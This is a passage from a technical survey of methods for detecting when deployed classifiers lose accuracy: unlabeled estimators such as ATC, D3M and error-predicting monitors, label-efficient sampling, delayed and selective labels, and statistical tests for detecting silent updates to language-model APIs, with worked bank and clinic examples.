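2. Find the threshold t for which the share of old cases that score below t equals the model's old error rate.
3. Report the share of new cases that score below t as the new error rate.

For the clinic's rule, t is a confidence of 67%, because 11.2% of the original patients were below that level. The share rises to 15.2% among the new patients.

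| Method | Estimated error rate on the new readings |
|---|---|
| Reweighting by reading | 13.8% |
| Average confidence | 13.8% |
| ATC | 15.2% |
| Reweighting by class share | 17.9% |

The true rate is 17.9% in the outbreak and 13.8% with the referrals, so ATC is wrong in both cases, though by less than the worst choice in each.

The threshold is chosen so that, on old data, the number of wrong predictions above it equals the number of right predictions below it. The estimate for new data is correct if the two numbers stay equal. Garg and colleagues studied a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature that usually agrees with the label. A classifier that relies on both makes mistakes only when the misleading feature disagrees with the label. They proved that ATC gives the right error rate if deployment changes only how often that happens. If the values of the reliable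 feature also move closer to the boundary, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

They then tested the methods on image and text classifiers, using test sets with many kinds of shift. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for one kind of network. All the methods used the version of the model recalibrated on old data. The reweighting column uses weights based on the model's confidence, not on the images themselves.

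| Shift | Average confidence | Reweighting | Two models' disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photos | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row. An error of 0.8 points is small enough for most monitoring, but the errors of 11 and 18 points occurred when the new images showed subtypes absent from the training data, such as other species within the same class. New kinds of case are a common reason to monitor a model. ATC's estimate also stays the same if the labels change but the inputs don't, however wrong the model's confident predictions have become.

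### Counting cases near the decision boundary

An earlier method uses the same signal to raise alarms without estimating accuracy. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, proposed monitoring the *margin density*, the share of cases in the region where the classifier is uncertain. A support vector machine has a built-in margin, the strip on either side of its decision boundary. For other classifiers, they trained several models on random subsets of the features and counted the cases on which these models were uncertain as a group.

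The motivation for margin density was that the same shift in the data can leave one classifier unaffected and make another, which relies on different features, much less accurate. Tests on the features alone cannot distinguish these cases, so they raise alarms about changes that do not affect accuracy. On six datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, margin density gave significantly fewer false alarms than a feature-based detector and performed about as well as a detector with all the labels.

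For the clinic, let the uncertain region be the readings that give a confidence below 67%. The margin density rises from 11.2% to 15.2%, the same numbers as in the ATC calculation. The standard test for a difference between two proportions reaches its critical value at about 550 patients per window, compared with 200 for the KS test on the readings. Margin density is less sensitive here, but it would not change if patients' readings shifted only within the very low range, a shift the KS test would flag.

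Sethi and Kantardzic write that the method can indirectly track changes in P(Y|X), but it can do so only when such a change also moves cases towards or away from the boundary. If fraudsters start to copy honest customers' purchases, their transactions lie well inside the region that the model classifies as honest with high confidence. The margin density may then fall while the model misses more fraud.

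### Learning where the model makes mistakes

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use a guide to errors other than confidence. They train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task if the first model fails mainly on a few recognizable groups.

Amoukou and colleagues build on a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that needs labels. It tracks the average error in deployment and raises an alarm when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the original error. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the user can check it after every case. Replacing the true errors with a second model's predictions is simple but unreliable, so Amoukou and colleagues only need that model to separate cases with high errors from the rest.

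They choose two thresholds on old labeled data, one that defines a high error and one on the predicted error that decides which cases to flag. At most a fifth of the flags may be wrong, and among the pairs of thresholds that satisfy this they take the one that catches the most high errors. In deployment they follow the share of flagged cases, using the fact that

share with high errors now ≥ share flagged now − share wrongly flagged now

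The last term is unknown without labels. The method assumes that it is no larger than it was on the old data.

Suppose 12% of the bank's old loans had high errors and the second model flagged 10% of all loans, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it now flags 15%, at least 15% − 2% = 13% have high errors under the assumption. A cautious test compares this 13% with the old 12%. A more powerful test compares it with 8%, the share that the second model correctly flagged before. Both tests also subtract a margin for sampling noise.

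In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption held in about half of the cases. In the rest, the share of wrong flags usually rose by less than one percentage point.

They created more than 7,000 shifts in four tabular datasets by leaving some groups out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. The second models explained only 10–26% of the variance in the size of the error, but the method still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same detector raised an alarm when given the true errors, so these figures measure agreement with a detector that has labels.

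In a harder experiment, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states over five years. The method detected 48% of the cases in which the error had risen, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. It probably missed the other cases partly because P(Y|X) differs between places, as Liu and colleagues found in similar census data. Its cautious bounds also reduce its power.

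Unlike a KS test on the features, this method ignores changes in groups that the model handles well. But it cannot detect a new kind of mistake, because the second model has learned only from old ones. If low-income applicants start to default twice as often and the mix of applicants stays the same, the second model flags the same number of loans as before.

### Disagreement between models

Models trained on the same data tend to agree where that data was plentiful and differ where it was sparse. The generalized disagreement equality (2021), listed in the table above, uses this pattern to estimate the error rate. It trains two models that differ only in their random starting point and takes the share of new cases on which they disagree as the estimate.

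Detectron, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, trains a new classifier to match the deployed model on the training data while contradicting it as often as possible on new cases. If contradicting the model is much easier on new cases than on held-out old ones, Detectron raises an alarm, because the old data no longer determine the right predictions. The method needs the training data and a new round of training for each batch.

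Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both requirements with a method called D3M. They give the network a last layer that produces a probability distribution over the class scores instead of a single set of scores. Drawing from this distribution yields many slightly different versions of the model. The method then works as follows:

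1. Take a random sample of old cases that the model did not train on, for example 50.
2. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for them, and find the set that differs most often from the model's ordinary predictions.
3. Record this maximum disagreement rate, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times to learn how it varies when nothing has changed.
4. Calculate the maximum disagreement rate on 50 new cases, and raise an alarm if it is above the 90th percentile of the recorded rates.

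The last step corresponds to α = 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three shifts that are known to lower accuracy. A heart disease model moved from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. A classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10) received newly collected, similar photographs. A model that detects cancer in tissue slides moved to a new hospital. The table gives the share of samples that led to an alarm.

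| Shift | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Test on the classifier's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

The two disagreement methods need far fewer cases than a two-sample test on the outputs. With 200 cases, D3M detected each of the three shifts at least 99% of the time. But Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well it detected these same shifts, which a bank waiting for an unknown change could not do. They also repeated the experiment until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unchanged data, and counted only those. Results still varied widely between runs. For heart disease with 20 cases, the detection rate averaged 25%,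 with a standard deviation of 28 points.

All three shifts in the table were harmful, so it can't show whether D3M also raises alarms for harmless ones. Hospital records of more than 200,000 patients provide some evidence. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on admissions up to 2017 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell over the following years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the other methods raised them more often. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, performed much worse on patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. All the methods detected this change once the sample included enough older patients.

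The theory behind D3M applies to two classes and assumes that the correct label for each input never changes, which excludes concept shift. It also needs a link between disagreement and errors. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the model has become less accurate, some alternative model that did well on the old data disagrees with it more on the new data. To prove the converse, that more disagreement means more errors, they require the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and ε is a small error rate. But the rise is a difference between two probabilities of the same event, so by the definition of total variation it can't exceed κ. The condition therefore never holds for a real change, and the proof doesn't establish the converse.

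Amoukou and colleagues give a counterexample in which a disagreement test raises a false alarm. The deployed model is perfect, and it stays perfect when the data move to a new region. Other models that fit the old data equally well can make different predictions there, and the test treats this disagreement as a sign of lower accuracy. In their experiment on health data, Detectron, a disagreement test, raised alarms in 66% of comparisons with 100 new cases and 88% with 1,000, although the data had not yet changed. A properly calibrated test should not raise so many false alarms, so their set-up may be part of the cause. Once the data had changed, Detectron detected 96–98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 40–74%, and at most 4% of its alarms were false.

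A test based on disagreement between models can also miss a loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues describe a situation in which the deployed model is poorly trained, so the alternative models already disagree with it at least as much on old data as on new data. The power of their test then stays close to the significance level α, however many samples it receives.

### Replaying a shift on labeled data

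A feature can change because of a fault in the software that records it, but all the methods so far assume that the people or objects it describes have changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing the observed changes in old labeled data and measuring how they affect the model.

Suppose a fault records half of the bank's high-income applicants as having low incomes. The recorded low-income share rises from 20% to 60%. If the bank treats this as a covariate shift and reweights its old loans, it will conclude that the default rate has risen to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8% and that the model's forecasts are right. But the applicants are the same, and 3.6% of them still default. The model now overestimates the risk of the high-income applicants recorded as having low incomes. The bank can discover this by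 recording half of the high incomes in its old loans as low, rerunning the model and comparing its forecasts with the known outcomes.

Leest and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a model that predicts which users will leave a music-streaming service. In one scenario, users really listen less. In another, a *join* (the step that attaches each user's listening history to the record) fails for half of the users, and the software fills in zeros. They estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, with importance weighting and with *optimal transport*, which pairs each new case with a similar old one and copies its label, assuming that the features changed but the outcomes did not. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

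| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When its assumption was wrong, each method did worse than assuming that the model performed as before. Both methods also did worse than this baseline when the two changes happened together.

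Their own procedure uses records that data systems can keep, such as whether each join succeeded, how old a stored value is, or which software version computed it. From these records the engineers estimate how often each fault occurs and introduce it at the same rate into the old labeled cases. They reweight those cases to match the new population, using only features that the faults have not affected, then run the model on them and score it against the known labels. By leaving out one fault at a time, they can also estimate how much accuracy each repair would restore. A KS test on the features can't distinguish a change in the population from a fault, or show which fault to fix first.

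Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve benchmark datasets and on records of streaming customers, taxi trips and LendingClub loans. They added simulated faults to data whose population already differed. Treating the population and the faults separately generally improved the estimates of both current performance and the gain from a repair. In the main experiments, the engineers knew which faults had occurred, which makes the task easier. A fault that leaves no record would look like a change in the population. The reweighting step also assumes that cases with the same values of the untouched features behave as before. If users of the same age and country now listen less and cancel more often, while a fault hides their listening activity, the replay reproduces the old behavior and misses the loss of accuracy.

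## How much does a small number of labels add?

Every accuracy estimate in the previous section depended on an assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm, and labels make that assumption unnecessary. If the bank labels a random sample of recent cases, the share that the model got wrong estimates its current error rate, whether P(X), P(Y|X) or both have changed.

### Counting errors in a random sample

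Suppose a model used to be right 90% of the time, and the bank wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 85%. For a one-sided test with α = 0.05 and a power of 80%, the number of labeled cases it needs is

n = ( [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₀ − p₁) )²

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The result is about 250. Among 250 cases, the model makes 25 errors on average at the old accuracy and 37.5 at the new one. An alarm at 34 or more errors is false about 4% of the time and detects the fall about 76% of the time. These figures differ slightly from the targets because errors come in whole numbers.

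| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labeled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |
| 89% | 5,730 |

Very few labels are needed to detect a large fall in accuracy. In the reversal example, where accuracy dropped from 90% to 10% and no input test could detect it, two labeled cases are enough. If the bank raises an alarm when the model gets both wrong, it has a 1% chance of a false alarm while accuracy is still 90% and an 81% chance of detecting the reversal. When the default rate doubled from 3.6% to 7.2%, about 210 randomly chosen loans with known outcomes would be enough to detect the change. Comparing incomes instead took 14,600 applicants in each window under label shift, and no number was enough under pure concept shift.

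The calculation assumes that the bank knows the old accuracy precisely. If the bank has to estimate that too, it needs about 540 labels from each period. The calculation also applies to one group at a time, so a bank that wants the same assurance about low-income applicants needs 250 labels from that group alone.

Random sampling is wasteful when errors are rare, because nearly every label confirms a correct prediction. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes dividing cases into groups by the model's score and labelling more cases from the groups where errors are likely. Suppose the model is wrong on 9% of the uncertain tenth of cases and on 0.1% of the rest. If the bank takes half its labels from the uncertain tenth and weights each group by its true share, it gets the same precision as random sampling with a third of the labels.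 The estimate remains unbiased if the model starts to make confident mistakes, but it becomes noisier, because each error found among the confident cases gets a large weight.

### Labels that arrive late or only for some cases

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, a delay that depends on neither the model nor the label makes the estimate lag but does not bias it. In lending, the delay does depend on the label, because defaults become known before repayments. The bank can avoid the resulting bias by evaluating the model on a month's loans only once they are all a year old, but the result is then a year out of date. For an earlier warning, it can compare the share of recent loans that default in their first three months with the share of older loans that did. Solozobov lists early outcomes of this kind among the signals that risk teams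 can monitor.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measures how delayed labels affect drift detection in a simulated mental-health application with 300 cases a day. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, falls from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that works without labels gives a reliable signal. If labels arrive at once, a label-based alarm set to go off when precision drops by more than 5% does so soon after the decline begins. With a one-week delay, it goes off several steps later, where each step is about 1.7 days. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for such outcomes, it does not go off before the simulation ends.

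Selective labels cause a different problem, because the missing cases differ from the rest. A refused loan has no outcome, so if the bank refuses all low-income applicants, its records can't show whether their default rate has changed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that selection can also look like drift. In the earlier example of job security, 10% of low-income applicants default overall, but only 5% of those with secure jobs do. If loan officers start to refuse applicants with insecure jobs, the default rate among low-income borrowers falls to 5%. The bank would conclude that P(Y|X) had changed, although the same people are applying.

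Retraining only on the accepted cases can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which every accepted case has a positive label, so the training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more extreme, until it reaches the limit of its allowed range.

The bank can fill the gap by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it would otherwise refuse 200 people a month and approves 5% of them at random, it gets ten extra outcomes a month, or 120 a year, at the cost of some extra defaults. Each outcome represents 20 of those applicants. Doctors cannot randomize when they decide whether to continue treating a patient after a cardiac arrest. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore scores the model on observed outcomes where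 these are reliable, and on experts' judgments of what would have happened in the uncertain cases.

### Letting a second model fill in missing labels

Labels often cost money while inputs are free, so several recent methods combine a few labels with many unlabelled cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model guess the missing labels and use the true ones to correct its bias. At each time step, the method works as follows:

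1. The second model labels the unlabelled cases, and the monitor calculates the deployed model's error rate against these synthetic labels.
2. On the cases with true labels, the monitor calculates the error rate twice, against the true labels and against the second model's.
3. It adds the difference between these two rates to the error rate from the unlabelled cases.

Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 12% of 10,000 unlabelled cases. In a random sample of 200 labeled cases, it disagrees with the true label 30 times (15%) and with the second model 22 times (11%). The corrected error rate is

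12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%

The second model's mistakes cancel out on average because they affect the 12% and the 11% equally. If 18 of the 200 cases count as errors under both kinds of label, the standard error of the estimate is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 using the 200 true labels alone. Reaching a standard error of 2.0 points without the second model would take about 320 true labels.

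The method also multiplies both synthetic error rates by a factor η, which it sets from past data. η is larger when the synthetic errors track the true ones more closely. If they don't track them at all, η goes to zero and the monitor uses only the labels. The estimate is unbiased for any η chosen before the new data arrive.

The monitor then averages the estimates over all the steps so far and applies the alarm rule from Podkopaev and Ramdas's label-based method, with a tolerance added to the bound on the old error rate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level. Zhang and colleagues call this guarantee "assumption-free", and it does hold however bad the second model is. But it requires the labeled cases to be a random sample of current cases, so a bank that has labels only for accepted applicants can't rely on it.

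The experiments used one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases per step, with a total false-alarm probability of 25%, much higher than the usual 5%.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with labels and a second model | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | step 600 | step 760 | step 800 |
| Language model answering exam questions | step 280 | step 500 | step 530 |

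With one label per step, the second model saved 40 labels out of 800 in the first task and 30 out of 530 in the second. Counting only from when the error passed the limit, the savings were 20% and 12%. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm in the first task. The savings depend on the quality of the second model. On the exam questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest second model and step 450 with the strongest. With η fixed at 1, the weakest gave an alarm at step 528, hardly earlier than with labels alone.

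The savings are smaller than in the example with 200 labels partly because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, so the bounds must allow for a wider range. The running average also reacts slowly after a long good period. If the error rate has been 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 15%, the average needs another 667 steps to pass 12%. Zhang and colleagues accept this delay because they want to detect lasting damage.

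### Betting on the predictions

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, use unlabelled cases in a test based on betting. In each round, the bettor fits a simple model to a fresh batch of labeled cases, uses it to predict the labels of a batch of unlabelled cases, and calculates a score K that grows with the number of predicted 1s. The bettor then repeats all of this on 128 artificial datasets drawn from the old distribution. The balance changes by a factor of

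129 · K / (K + sum of the 128 artificial scores)

If nothing has changed, the real dataset is one of 129 interchangeable ones. Their factors always add up to 129, so the real dataset's factor is 1 on average and the bet is fair, however poor the predictions are. If K is consistently 20% above the artificial scores, the balance grows by about 20% a round and reaches 20 after 17 rounds.

For pure concept shift, the team simulated 15 labeled and 135 unlabeled cases per round, with a binary feature and a binary label. Their test had more power than likelihood-ratio tests on the labels or a test based on prediction-powered estimates. Adding it to a combination of those tests also increased the combination's power, and the gain was largest when the feature was only weakly correlated with the label.

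This result is consistent with the limit on unlabelled data. Under pure concept shift, the unlabelled inputs have the same distribution before and after the change and are independent of the labelled batch, so they cannot raise the maximum power achievable with the labels alone. The improvement must come from using the labels more effectively than the other tests did.

The test assumes that P(X) has not changed. If it has, the balance can grow even though P(Y|X) is the same, so the bank would also need an input test such as KS. The choice of score matters too, because a score that only counts predicted 1s would miss the reversal example, where the share of 1s stays the same. Tenzer and colleagues prove that their test has power when the probability of a 1 rises for some inputs and stays the same for the others. They also need to know the old distribution well enough to draw artificial datasets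 from it, because errors in their estimate of it can raise the false-alarm rate.

### Separating mild input shift from a changed relation

Even with labels, a test can raise an alarm about a harmless change in the inputs. The conformal test martingale, for example, accumulates evidence that the labeled cases' ranks are not evenly spread. If the patient population gets younger, and younger patients are easier to predict, the ranks become uneven even though the model is still reliable. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the martingale to reduce such alarms.

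Their method runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. Once this detects a change, the main martingale applies importance weighting to the old cases, with weights from a domain classifier. Under covariate shift the ranks become even again, so the main martingale stays low. It grows if P(Y|X) has changed or if the new inputs are so different that reweighting the old cases cannot reproduce them. The two martingales together suggest a cause:

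| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No change |
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift |
| High | High | Covariate shift too large to correct |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

The third diagnosis is unreliable, because a mild covariate shift combined with a concept shift gives the same pattern.

In a test on medical spending data with a harmless input shift, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. The weighted method's prediction intervals became narrower and still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. For concept shift, Prinster and colleagues compared the average number of cases before an alarm, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

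| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking the rate of missed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weighting therefore slows detection very little. When the team instead fixed the average time to a false alarm at 20,000 cases, the advantage over tracking missed intervals was much smaller, and it disappeared for bicycle rentals (156 cases versus 154).

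The method reduces unnecessary alarms but still needs a label for every case it monitors. Its false-alarm guarantee assumes accurate weights. An alarm can also indicate an improvement, because the bettor wins when new cases become either more or less predictable. A later version of the paper corrects the main theorem by adding a missing condition on how the data may depend on their past. The correction does not affect the application to covariate shift.

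### Buying labels only after an alarm

Another way to save on labels is to run an unlabeled test continuously and request labels only when it raises an alarm. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) describes two such detectors. The first runs a KS test on each feature. After an alarm, it requests labels and tests each feature together with the label, using a two-dimensional KS test. The second monitors the classifier's uncertainty. After an alarm, it trains a classifier on the labeled cases from one side of the suspected change, tests it on those from the other side, and checks whether the error is larger than when the cases are randomly shuffled.

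The labels reduce false alarms, but they can't add detections. The detector reports drift only if the unlabelled test raises an alarm first, so

power of the whole detector ≤ power of the unlabelled test

Under pure concept shift, the right-hand side is the false-alarm rate. One of the team's eight artificial datasets, 4CR, keeps P(X) fixed while P(Y|X) changes. Both detectors requested no labels on it and found no drift, while three detectors given all the labels scored between 0.86 and 0.98 out of 1. On USENET1, a stream of messages in which a simulated user's interests change, the KS version again requested no labels, and accuracy stayed at 57%, the same as without monitoring. The uncertainty version found all the changes using 31% of the labels, and accuracy reached 85%.

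The joint distribution of the features can change even when no single feature does, as in the earlier example where the correlation between income and debt reversed. Yu and colleagues argue that the joint distribution probably hasn't changed if no single feature has, but this example shows that the conclusion does not follow. A KS version of the detector would never trigger a request for labels after such a change.

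A fixed labelling schedule avoids the problem. Pham and colleagues divide each window of cases into clusters and ask an expert to label one case from each, or 0.6–0.8% of all cases. They use these labels to retrain their inspector model. On three datasets with changes in P(Y|X) but none in P(X), this method found 80–100% of the changes, but 29–52% of its alarms were false. A rival method, ECHO, requests labels when the classifier's confidence is low, and the number it requested varied unpredictably. On one of these datasets, it requested 0.03% of the labels and found half of the changes. On another, it requested all of them.

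Suppose a team can get 1,000 labels a year. If it labels cases at random throughout the year, it gets 250 labels a quarter, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% that lasts the whole quarter, whatever its cause. Four such tests a year have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. If the team instead saves its labels for input alarms, it can check the model within days of a visible change in the inputs, but it may never check it after a pure concept shift. If it splits the labels evenly between the two methods, the random half takes six months to reach 250 labels, and the other half is enough for two checks a year after input alarms.

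## Can the same tests show that a language model has changed?

Many companies use a language model that runs on another company's servers. Their software sends the model a text, called the prompt, through an application programming interface (API) and receives an answer. The provider can update the model, compress it to save computing power or replace it, and the customer sees only the answers. Two-sample tests work better here than for the bank, because the customer can send the same prompts again at any time and compare the answers.

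*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model developers and seven companies that host other developers' models. No provider published information that would let an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluations. All nine developers offer dated or numbered model names, but only two publish a central list of the versions their general names currently point to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name *deepseek-chat* since May 2024 but has pointed it to several versions. A provider can also change the safety filters, the hidden instructions or the server software behind a fixed version name. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), providers reserve the right to do this in their terms of use and do not always announce it.

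### What the tester can observe

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to the prompt x. If the tester draws prompts with fixed probabilities π(x), the pairs of prompts and answers follow the distribution

π(x) · M(y|x)

The tester uses the same π before and after, so any difference between the two sets of pairs must come from M. The test therefore examines a conditional distribution, so the limit on tests of unlabelled inputs does not apply.

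The test detects changes in M(y|x), the distribution of the model's answers, but not in P(Y|X), the distribution of the correct answers. If a country elects a new president, an unchanged model keeps naming the old one. Its accuracy falls, but its answers have the same distribution as before, so the test raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate. The test also misses changes in what customers ask, because the tester chooses the prompts.

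### KS tests on features of the text

The simplest method measures a few numerical features of each answer and runs a KS test on each feature. For *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues sent five OpenAI models 44 prompts, each asking for a fictional review, news story or tweet, and collected 22,000 texts from each model. The features included word count, share of long words, emotional tone and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under GPT-2, an older model.

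As a check, they split each model's texts into halves of 11,000. The KS test on perplexity showed no significant difference between the halves for any of the five models, with p-values from 0.23 to 0.90. Between different models, the KS statistic D ranged from 0.18 to 0.52.

A provider may switch models while the tester is still collecting answers, so Dima and colleagues also mixed texts from two successive models. They compared collections in which the new model's share differed by 1 to 10 percentage points. With 11,000 texts in each collection, the KS test on word count detected a 3-point difference in 97% of comparisons but never detected a 2-point difference. With 22,000 texts in each, it detected a 2-point difference in 84% of comparisons but never a 1-point difference. A 1-point difference can change D by at most 0.01, which is below the critical value of 0.013 for 22,000 texts.

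The tests gave no alarms below these limits, which is suspicious because independent samples would give some false alarms by chance. The collections in each pair probably shared most of their texts. For perplexity, D was 0.365 between the two pure collections and 0.003 for a 1% difference in the mixture, whereas two independent samples of 22,000 texts typically give a D of about 0.008. With separately collected samples, detection would fall off more gradually as the difference in the mixture shrank.

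The method can also detect a change in hidden instructions. Dima and colleagues generated 3,000 book reviews with Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They then added a line to the hidden instructions telling the model to ignore the statement that it was the saddest model ever. Individual reviews looked ordinary, but the average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the KS test gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶. The score also fell, to 0.48, when the line said "happiest" instead.

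### A kernel test on whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the most common starting point for later work, applies maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to complete answers. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). For example, "The bank is open today" and "The bank was open late" agree at three positions out of five. If the model has changed, answers from the same date tend to agree more often than answers from different dates.

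This kernel can miss some changes even with unlimited data. A kernel that only checks whether two answers are identical would detect any change given enough data, but a small sample of long answers may contain no identical pairs. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, ten answers to each and at most 50 tokens per answer. Their test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Its power was much lower when the only change was storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32. After 42 steps of fine-tuning (further training on new examples), the power was above 50%, even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

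In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by a particular company, against the weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

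### Log-probabilities of a single token

Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain far more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on them:

1. Send the prompt "x" ten times on each of two dates, requesting one token of output and the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
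2. Average each token's log-probability over the ten requests from each date.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two dates for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
4. Shuffle the 20 requests between the dates many times to obtain a p-value.

If two tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 on the first date and −0.62 and −1.05 on the second, the statistic is the average absolute change, (0.12 + 0.15)/2 = 0.135. A meaningless prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or compression usually changes nearly all the weights, which slightly alters the probabilities for every prompt.

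The team made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. The log-probability test scored 0.915, a test of accuracy on 100 algebra questions 0.878, and the kernel test 0.670. The kernel test reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half of the weights were removed, compared with a sixteenth for the algebra test and a thousandth or less for the log-probability test.

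Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The number of false alarms among the 37 is therefore unknown.

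### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reached similar accuracy using only the returned tokens. They exploit the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If two tokens A and B have scores that differ by g and all others are far behind, then at temperature τ

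P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ))

Suppose the scores are tied and a small update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, P(A) rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need about 630,000 answers from each date to detect this with 80% power. At a temperature of 0.001, P(A) rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a tester can detect with a few answers. If A was already ahead by 1, the model chooses A at the low temperature before and after the update, so the test can't detect the update.

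To find prompts with nearly tied answers, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give different answers. Exact ties should be rare, but rounding and small variations in the servers' calculations make them common. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints.

The monitoring test compares three new answers to each of five tied prompts with 50 reference answers collected earlier for that prompt. Three answers to one tied prompt all match by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens for all five prompts only about once in a thousand tests. The test had an AUC of 0.90 on the altered open models. The kernel test, also run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at about 30 times the cost.

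Over 23 days, eight of 53 monitored endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes happened because the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model on January 29, 2026.

### Queries, cost and the smallest detectable change

The yearly costs in the two papers by Chauvin's team are not comparable, because the 2025 figure of $0.14 covers one request an hour and the 2026 figure of $2.20 covers a complete test every hour. The table therefore gives the cost of the new answers for one test, excluding the reference sample, at both papers' prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

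| Method | New requests per test | Cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
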